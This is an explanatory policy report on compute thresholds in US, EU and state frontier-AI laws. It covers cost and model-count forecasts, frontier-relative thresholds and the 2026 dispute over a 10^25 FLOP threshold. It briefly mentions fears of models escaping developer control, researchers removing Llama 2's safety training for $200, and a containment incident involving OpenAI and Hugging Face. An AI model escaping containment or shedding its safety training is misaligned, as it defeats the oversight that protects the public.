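# Safeguards for keeping compute rules confined to frontier AI development

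## What compute rules cover and how their scope can grow

A compute rule is a law or regulation that places duties on developers who train an AI model using more than a set amount of computing power. The first was Executive Order 14110, which US President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since adopted their own. Legislators aim these rules at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which they fear could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a large cyberattack or escape their developers' control. Most of the duties concern disclosure, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. Illinois will also require an audit.

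Computing power gets cheaper, and nearly everyone uses some of it. A rule written for a handful of companies may therefore come to cover small firms, university researchers or ordinary computer users, a process known as scope creep. Drafters can try to prevent this with clauses such as thresholds that change over time, exemptions, expiry dates, limits on how a government may use the data it collects, and compulsory reviews. But a clause that exempts small firms may also leave a dangerous model unregulated.

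### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one such operation. A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, the computer performs about six operations per parameter: two to pass the token forward through the model (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work backwards and find how each parameter should change. That gives a standard approximation:

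training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the 10^26 threshold that American legislators have used.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that a single Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 of these chips running for a year at their full rated speed, and real training runs fall well short of that speed.

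Both estimates describe pre-training, the one very large run that produces the base model, which developers then fine-tune. California's law also counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Heim and Koessler advise against this because downstream firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and because the extra compute was usually about 1% of the pre-training figure. The largest share they knew of among large models was 14%. Still, the model in the example above needs only about 4% more compute to exceed California's threshold.

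### Why legislators chose compute

A developer can calculate how much compute a training run uses, and an outsider, such as the cloud company renting out the chips, can check the figure. Once the developer has settled on the model's size and training data, it can work out the total before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, adds that because large amounts of compute cost millions of dollars, a threshold can spare small companies, universities and individual researchers.

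The cost of training keeps a compute rule narrow. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) puts the price of 10^26 operations at no less than $100 million. That looks low, because the rental price and chip speed the paper assumes give roughly $520 million for a full 10^26 run. The $100 million figure fits a run the size of GPT-4's, about a fifth as large. Few could pay either amount. In the California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, State Senator Scott Wiener gave the same reason for California's threshold, saying that companies past 10^26 were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

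Compute thresholds measure risk only indirectly, because compute is a proxy for a model's abilities, which are in turn a proxy for the risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that definitions built on proxies for proxies tend to drift from their purpose. Heim and Koessler accept the point and conclude that regulators should use a threshold as a first filter to decide which models to examine, and generally leave the choice of precautions to later tests. Catching a few harmless models does little damage if crossing the threshold only requires a firm to notify someone, but every mistake is serious if the firm has to stop.

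### The main rules and their status

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office in January 2025, but its compute threshold of 10^26 operations remained in state legislation. California's legislature had already put that threshold into SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A year later Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53. New York then rewrote most of its RAISE Act to match SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final version to March 27, 2026. In July, Illinois enacted what *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies as the first state requirement for independent yearly audits. The law's main duties, on audits and safety frameworks, begin in 2028, according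 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that its sponsors drew it from a broader package, the Great American AI Act. The description of the bill's tiers below comes from the *Section-by-Section Summary* by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors.

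| Rule | Trigger | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of "systemic risk", which the developer may rebut | In force since August 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26, counting later modifications; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 1, 2026 |
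| New York RAISE Act | Closely follows California, with the same two thresholds | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Closely follows California; adds yearly audits of large developers | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | More than 10^26, counting later modifications; two higher tiers set by revenue and AI spending | House bill, introduced July 23, 2026; not law |

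The three state laws may not survive in this form. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties of this kind on AI developers, and Trahan's office says it targets all three statutes. But Congress has been slow, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. At the end of November, the privacy group EPIC was still contesting every federal attempt to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

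The European rule is the widest in the table. Its threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the European Commission may also designate a model below it as covered. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current US state law.

### How a rule spreads, and the guardrails against it

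Most proposals for keeping compute rules narrow go back, in substance, to the five guardrails that Sastry and colleagues set out in February 2024:

1. Leave small-scale AI computing, and computing that has nothing to do with AI, out of the rules altogether.
2. Protect privacy, through both legal practice and technology.
3. Use compute controls only for harms that justify prevention in advance.
4. Revisit the thresholds and the lists of controlled technology, at least every year.
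5. Write limits on the regulator's powers, and fair procedures, into the law, preferably the statute itself.

The authors came from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, and most of them saw promise in governing AI through compute, so the list is in effect a set of conditions from people sympathetic to the idea. They support the first guardrail by pointing to how small the target is. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

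A rule with a fixed compute threshold can cover more models as technology advances, even if nobody amends it. When Biden's order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, no model had crossed it. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, names Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first to cross it and cites a projection of more than 200 by 2030. Sastry and colleagues had written that no start-up would operate at that scale. xAI, the company behind Grok 3, was well funded but less than two years old when it released the model. The yearly review in the fourth guardrail addresses this kind of growth. So do thresholds that adjust by formula, and second tests based on revenue or spending, which exempt a small firm from the heavier duties even after it can afford 10^26 operations.

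Legislators may also widen a rule deliberately. In a finding in SB 53, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature states that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require additional legislation. Amendments can add duties as well as extend a rule to more people. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought new language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. No clause can stop a later legislature from amending a law, but a compulsory review or a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless legislators renew it, can make them look at how the rule has worked. Under the third guardrail, compute rules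 would cover only harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards. Discrimination and misuse of personal data would then belong in other statutes, a separation Maldonado argues for.

Broad interpretation is harder for outsiders to see. One of the two definitions in Biden's order covered models that someone could "easily" modify to perform dangerous tasks well, and the order left the Department of Commerce to set and update the technical conditions. An official could have interpreted those words very broadly. The final version of SB 1047, which was vetoed, left much less room for this because an agency could change only the compute figure in the definition. That limit is an example of the fifth guardrail, to which Sastry and colleagues would add public comment on draft rules, inspectors general and review by the courts. *Legal Considerations* notes that American courts have recently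 become less willing to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, which makes overreach easier to challenge but also makes sensible updates harder.

The scope of compute rules can also grow when drafters close loopholes. A developer might stop training just short of the threshold and finish the work by fine-tuning, or train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation). The natural response is to cover those activities too. SB 1047 treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as covered in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models. Such clauses are reasonable defences against evasion, but they bring the law closer to firms that never did a frontier-scale training run. The proposed limits on this expansion are exemptions for small developers, open-source release and research,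 along with cost floors like the $10 million in SB 1047.

The last way a compute rule's scope can grow is through reuse of the data it collects. A rule that requires cloud companies to identify their customers, or developers to report on their training runs, creates records that a government could later use for another purpose, even if the list of regulated firms never grows. Under the second guardrail, Sastry and colleagues would limit identity checks to direct buyers of very large amounts of AI computing. They also hope for technology that would show a regulator whether a computation followed the rules and reveal nothing else, perhaps in a single bit of information, though they leave open whether it can be made secure. In the meantime, the law has to protect the data through a purpose limit, which bars officials from using it for anything other than its original purpose, and data minimization,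 which means collecting little and deleting it on time.

### Rules that narrow until they miss their target

Compute rules can also miss models they should cover. Algorithms improve, so developers need less compute each year to produce the same abilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research estimating that, for language models, this gain is equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that pace, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the European threshold. Specialised models may never come near the threshold. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts do, took less than 10^23 operations to train. Biden's order set a separate, much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because such models might help someone design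 a biological weapon. Sastry and colleagues also describe researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

How much this matters depends on which dangers one worries about most. If the main worry is new abilities that nobody has prepared for, a threshold that rises with the frontier loses little, because a few rich companies will still build the most capable models as long as extra compute keeps improving them. But if the worry is a fixed ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, the threshold ought to fall as training becomes more efficient. Heim and Koessler list reasons for moving it in both directions and do not claim that either is always right. Progress in algorithms is a reason to lower the threshold, because it allows models below it to have dangerous abilities, and also a reason to raise it, because it lets less wealthy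 developers build models above it.

Small drafting changes can alter a compute rule's scope without much debate. In May 2024, SB 1047 covered a model that either passed 10^26 operations or could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The final version dropped the performance test and required a model to pass the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations* explains that the "or" guarded against missing capable models that used little compute, while the "and" guarded against covering models that used a lot of compute but cost little. New York made a similar choice when it dropped distilled models from the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* plays down that change because the law still covers the most advanced developers. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds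 but not lower them, so if models trained with less than 10^26 operations gained a dangerous ability, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

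## What happens to a fixed compute threshold over time

As chips get cheaper, a fixed compute threshold can cover too many developers. At the same time, it can miss capable models as better algorithms let developers train them with less compute.

### What 10^26 operations cost

Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2 an hour. Then:

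10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $140 million

A developer with 32,000 such chips would finish the run in about three months. The $140 million covers only the final run, not staff, data or earlier experiments. Sastry and colleagues' assumptions give $520 million, nearly four times as much, so the estimate depends heavily on the chip and the rental price. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 costs about $14 million.

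*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses an estimate that AI chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. At that rate, if the price of a chip-hour stays at $2, the price of an operation halves about every 17 months.

| Halvings of price | Years from now, at that pace | Cost of 10^26 operations | Cost of 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $140 million | $14 million |
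| 2 | 2.8 | $35 million | $3.5 million |
| 4 | 5.5 | $9 million | $0.9 million |
| 6 | 8.3 | $2 million | $0.2 million |

Rental prices can also rise when chips are scarce, so the dates are only illustrative. But within about six years, a start-up with ordinary venture funding could afford a run that only a few companies can pay for now. Hobbyists would have to wait much longer. A single chip of the kind assumed here would take about 7,900 years to perform 10^26 operations, and at the same rate of improvement, one chip could do it in a year only after about 18 years.

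Lower-precision arithmetic can further cut the price of reaching a fixed threshold. California's definition counts "integer or floating-point operations", so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a more precise 16-bit one. Older chips usually do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's Rubin chips. A developer who switches to 8-bit training could thus reach 10^26 operations for half the money or less, without necessarily getting a better model.

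### How many models will cross the threshold

In a forecast published in April 2025, Kumar and Manning first estimated how fast the world's total AI computing would grow. They had two conflicting rates. Training compute in a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had grown 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while a forecast by Romeo Dean had all AI computing growing 3.4-fold a year. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight of Epoch's, a choice they call subjective, and arrived at about 4.1-fold a year.

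Next they assigned 40% of that compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to training models that developers release. The rest would go to experiments and running models for users. They divided the training share among models of different sizes. In the 2023 data, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, and about 9% to models in the next factor of ten down. Because nobody knows how large the largest run will be, they let it take anywhere from 5% to 50% of a year's training compute and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

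The table gives the median forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

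A fixed threshold captures more new models each year. At the European threshold, the median estimate is 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would instead capture 14 to 16 new models a year.

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90% interval. This is limited support for the method because they had fitted the model to data from those same years and the intervals are wide. For 2023, the interval for models above 10^24 ran from 13 to 44, and the actual count was 19. The method did better on 2024, which they had left out of the fit. It predicted 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch had found 24. However, they had fixed the size of that year's largest model in advance.

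These are counts of models, but a compute rule places duties on companies. One company may release several large models a year, so 165 models could come from a few dozen developers or fewer. The forecast also includes models released only in China, which neither American nor European rules would reach. But it leaves out modified versions that might count separately, and draws on a database limited to notable models. Kumar and Manning therefore regard their medians as closer to a lower bound, though less so for models near the frontier.

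Epoch's figures are broadly in line with the forecast. In April 2025 it counted about 30 models above 10^25, six of them released in the previous two months, and two above 10^26. At that pace, the total above 10^25 would have reached about 55 by December, above the forecast's median of 45 but within its interval. For 10^26, Maldonado cites an Epoch projection of roughly 30 notable models by 2027. Kumar and Manning's medians are 24 for the end of 2026 and 47 for the end of 2027. This agreement is limited reassurance because both forecasts rely on Epoch's estimates of how much compute past models used, and AI companies usually keep the real figures secret.

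### Capable models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far less. McCandlish wrote that they included models that "have pushed the frontier of capabilities". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that McCandlish also said outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude.

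backslashN reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the base model is complete. These models are thus below California's threshold even though the state counts that later work. Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, and "most" leaves room for larger ones. Nesov's guess is that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable took more than 10^26 operations, and probably Opus 5.5 too, while several earlier Opus models took less. Nesov had previously estimated 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series. If the new guess is right, the old one was at least three times too high, and forecasts built on outside estimates may contain errors of the same kind.

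A company that has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations is still a frontier developer under California's law. But the reports it requires for each new frontier model do not cover the company's smaller models, however capable they are. McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident had already fallen outside the rules because they rely on the 10^26 threshold.

McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Cheaper chips add to their effect. If algorithmic gains are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, as estimated earlier, the two trends together halve the cost of reproducing a given ability about every six months. In three years, a developer could match an ability that now requires 10^26 operations and $140 million for roughly $2 million, while staying below every current general threshold. Another developer could spend $31 million on a full run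 of 10^26 operations and would have to comply, even if its model was far from the frontier at that time.

The nine-month doubling time may now be too long. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text. This estimate doesn't translate directly into a new doubling time, because improvement on tests of ability has not sped up as much.

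Loss also misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. A compute threshold has a similar weakness when reinforcement learning is a small part of total training compute, because the model can improve a great deal while its operation count barely changes. Maldonado adds that reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a training total leaves out.

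All this weakens the premise that the most capable models are those trained with the most compute, which supporters of compute thresholds once had good reason to accept. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the SB 1047 veto in 2024, observed that this had consistently been true of the leading language models. Like Heim and Koessler, it treated the threshold as a first filter, though one that would slowly rise. The most capable models of 2026 may still be the largest, but a model evidently no longer needs 10^26 operations to advance the frontier.

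The article makes a stronger practical argument that, without such a filter, start-ups would have to pay for expensive tests on every new model. McCandlish also proposes to keep using compute, but to consider a model's actual abilities and the speed of AI-driven research alongside it.

How far the threshold should fall depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. backslashN considered the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov was less sure. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer methods have cut the requirement to a third, matching it would still take about 10^26. If those guesses are right, the American threshold is about right for a model that capable today, but would be too high after another improvement of similar size.

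### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic had backed California's threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point, but in June 2026 its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) recommended one ten times lower. Under the framework, a developer would have duties only if it trained models using more than 10^25 operations and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as the companies that would qualify.

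The companies covered would have to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, hire an independent evaluator and run a security programme. Anthropic based the compute threshold on its understanding of how much compute it takes to train potentially dangerous models. It expected that this amount might fall further, in which case a test of abilities might have to supplement or replace the threshold.

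The proposal became a public dispute in October, when *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. He said the bill translated the framework into legislative language and accepted that parts could be better.

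David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the compute threshold. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He commented again on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said the proposed threshold was about 100 times lower than the 10^27 operations of leading models. He also argued that rich laboratories would gain an advantage over small firms because they could absorb compliance costs more easily.

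Part of this is a factual disagreement about how much compute leading models use. McCandlish's disclosure, four days after Sacks's second objection, does not refute the figure of 10^27, because it concerns most Claude models and leaves open how much compute the largest ones took. Anthropic also doesn't know how much its competitors use. But if some frontier models took less than 10^26 operations, they are less than ten times above the proposed threshold. For a model of 3 × 10^26, the figure in Nesov's example, the gap is 30-fold. Kumar and Manning had expected only about two models above 10^27 by the end of 2026. Sacks's 100-fold gap may therefore be accurate for the largest training runs but far too high for other leading models. The companies could settle the question by publishing their totals, though McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic's disclosure had a competitive downside.

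Even if every model's compute total were published, Sacks and Anthropic could still disagree about whom the law should cover. Sacks wants rules for the companies at the frontier and judges the threshold by how far it is from there. Anthropic's test is how much compute a dangerous model requires, however large other models become.

Sacks is right that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would by itself exclude few serious developers, since a training run of that size costs about $14 million. Anthropic's framework exempts start-ups through its revenue and spending tests. How much of Silicon Valley the rule eventually covers would therefore depend mainly on how many firms earn $500 million a year from AI. Anthropic would adjust that amount for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry, so the number of covered companies could rise considerably without including any start-ups.

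McCandlish also answered the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals. Since the company believes it trains more efficiently than others, it expects a threshold of 10^25 to cover more of its own models than most competitors' models. That may be true, but the number of models covered is a weaker guide to cost, because a company that already writes safety reports can add another model far more cheaply than a newcomer can set up the whole process.

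Critics who want stricter regulation also attacked Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, because evaluators could certify themselves and the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. Yet the FRONTIER Act keeps the threshold of 10^26, and most Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. On Hashim's reading, Anthropic's bill would apply to smaller models than the FRONTIER Act does but give the government less power over them.

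## Thresholds that move with the frontier

Legislators can write a formula that moves a compute threshold automatically, let officials change the threshold, or measure something other than compute. In its simplest form, a formula lets the company with the largest training run decide whom the law covers, even though it sounds like the most neutral choice.

### A formula tied to the largest run

The basic frontier-relative threshold is:

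threshold = compute of the largest known training run ÷ k

The threshold is the compute used in the largest training run so far, divided by k, a number the legislature chooses. If k is 10 and the largest run used 10^27 operations, the threshold is 10^26. When a company trains a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26. The rule then no longer covers a developer whose largest model used 3 × 10^26 operations, even though that developer hasn't changed anything.

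A five-fold rise would take about a year at the recent pace. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission. If chips become 1.65 times as efficient over the same year, the cost of reaching the threshold rises from $140 million to about $420 million. The formula therefore more than offsets cheaper chips and exempts richer companies each year.

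Kumar and Manning sketch how a regulator could run such a rule. At the start of a three-month period, the regulator would note the largest existing model, and the rule would apply to any model trained in that period that was at least a tenth as large. The table gives their April 2025 forecast of how many new models a year this would cover, for three values of k. Each cell shows the median, with the 90% interval in brackets.

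| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of about 3 of the largest | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |
| Within a factor of 10 | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
| Within a factor of about 32 | 20 (12–39) | 22 (11–46) | 24 (11–50) | 23 (11–55) |

The medians barely change, whereas a fixed threshold catches more new models every year. Much of that steadiness comes from the way Kumar and Manning built the forecast. Suppose the largest run uses L operations and takes a share s of all the compute that goes into released models that year. The total is then L ÷ s, and about 90% of it goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If those models average 0.4 × L (an illustrative figure), then:

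number of models ≈ 0.9 × (L ÷ s) ÷ (0.4 × L) ≈ 2.25 ÷ s

L cancels out, so the count doesn't depend on how large training runs become. It depends on how far one company is ahead of the others. With s at 16%, roughly the middle of the range in the simulation, the count is 14 models. At 5% it is 45, and at 50% it is four or five. The rule will therefore still cover more models if many companies catch up with the leader.

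Past counts also varied more than the medians. From 2020 to 2023, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7, 19, 16 and 11. When Kumar and Manning ran their method on those years, it gave medians of 12, 9, 9 and 9. Every actual count fell inside the 90% interval, but a regulator that had staffed for the median would have had about twice the expected work in 2021.

### Secret totals, outliers and rivals

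To tie a threshold to the largest training run, the regulator has to know how large that run was, and AI companies rarely say. If the regulator relies on outside estimates that are wrong by a factor of three, the threshold will be wrong by the same factor. Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies might also time their disclosures to influence the threshold. A company could announce a very large run to raise the threshold and exempt its own smaller models, or say nothing to keep the threshold low and its closest rivals covered.

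The regulator could collect the totals in confidence, but anyone who knows k could multiply the published threshold by it to recover the leader's figure. A moving threshold also makes planning harder. Training runs typically take two to six months, and at five-fold annual growth the threshold would more than double in six months. A developer could spend months preparing for duties that no longer applied when the model was finished.

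One unusually large run can also remove all the others from the rule's coverage. Suppose the five largest runs use 10^27, 9 × 10^26, 7 × 10^26, 5 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 operations. With k = 10, the threshold is 10^26 and all five are covered. If a sixth company then trains a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold rises to 10^27 and only that company's run is above it. This is plausible, since GPT-3 alone accounted for 46% of the training compute that Kumar and Manning count for 2020.

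Using the third-largest run instead would solve most of this. In the example, the threshold would move only from 7 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues suggest following the overall growth trend of frontier models, which also hides any single company's total. But a threshold tied to a trend can rise faster than the runs themselves. If the formula assumes 4.5-fold growth a year and the largest run only doubles each year, then after two years the threshold will have risen 20-fold and the largest run four-fold. A threshold that began at a tenth of the largest run would then be at half of it.

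A better data source does not answer the deeper objection that a model does not become safer because a rival trains a bigger one. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen in January can still do so in December. The best reply is that the rule is aimed at unfamiliar models. Erben and colleagues point out that society adapts, and that newer models may help defend against what older ones can do. *Legal Considerations* cites a precedent in the Toxic Substances Control Act, which restricts the manufacture of any "new" chemical, meaning one not on a list kept by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Under that approach, models would leave the frontier category once regulators understood them.

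I find the precedent only partly convincing as a defence of the formula, because the agency controls how chemicals are added to the list. Under a frontier-relative threshold, a model stops being covered by the rule when another company spends more money, whether or not anyone has studied the model.

### Pairing the formula with an absolute test

The usual fix is to add a test that does not depend on rivals, but a fixed compute threshold does not work as that test. If a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, only the fixed threshold matters once the largest run passes 10^27. If a model has to exceed both thresholds to be covered, only the relative one matters after that point.

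The absolute test therefore has to measure something else, or trigger different duties. A law could cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, plus any model that tests show to have a listed dangerous ability. Or it could require incident reports from every developer above 10^26 operations and audits only from those near the frontier. The ability test has a drawback for anyone worried about scope creep, because it could bring in a small firm with an efficient model. A law meant to prevent catastrophes should still cover that firm.

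Erben and colleagues considered an automatic formula for updating the threshold but leaned towards a permanent expert body that would regularly review it. Current laws and bills also rely on people to update their thresholds.

### The FRONTIER Act's raise-only power

Section 3(f) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026) would let an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill creates, raise the figure of 10^26 operations and the revenue and spending amounts that define the two higher tiers. The Under Secretary could not lower them.

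The official would have to set each threshold where it best separates developers whose work presents catastrophic risk from those whose work does not. The bill lists the factors to consider: more efficient algorithms and hardware, the changing cost of training, inflation and the effect on regulated firms. At least every two years, the official would have to decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the decision and the reasons for it. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation appears. It would apply only to duties that arise from then on, so a developer no longer covered would still be liable for earlier violations.

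These instructions require the official to consider better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold, but the official can respond only by leaving it unchanged. The text is also unclear about whether an official who had raised the threshold too far could withdraw the increase.

The 180-day delay is odd too. Advance notice helps firms that a change will newly cover, but raising the threshold covers no new firms. The delay keeps firms under the rule for six months after the government has decided they don't belong there.

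Rulemaking would add to the wait. The bill requires the ordinary federal procedure, with a published proposal and public comments. This takes from several months to several years, according to *Legal Considerations*, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. If the official began the first review after two years and took another year to finish the regulation, the first increase would arrive three and a half years after enactment. By then, at the rate of improvement assumed earlier, 10^26 operations would cost about $24 million instead of $140 million. The official could start sooner, and Congress could speed up the process by shortening the comment period or setting a deadline for the final rule.

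### The European Commission's unused power

The European Commission can move its threshold in either direction. Article 51(3) of the AI Act, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, requires it to amend the figure by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a binding measure that the Commission writes, though the European Parliament or the Council of member states can veto it. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but it sets no deadline and doesn't specify whether either should raise or lower the threshold.

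The Act also allows corrections for individual models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. It can then argue under Article 52 that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it (Recital 111).

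The EU AI Act's threshold is already partly relative to the frontier. It creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. A developer whose model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train could therefore argue that the most advanced models have since surpassed it. But it would have to argue this for each model, whereas a higher threshold would remove the presumption for all such models at once.

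Pressure to raise the EU's compute threshold for "systemic" AI models has grown since at least July 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief governments that September and preferred to handle the question separately from its wider simplification of digital law. When the Commission proposed that simplification in November, the technology lobby CCIA complained to Euronews (2025) that the package was a missed chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold".

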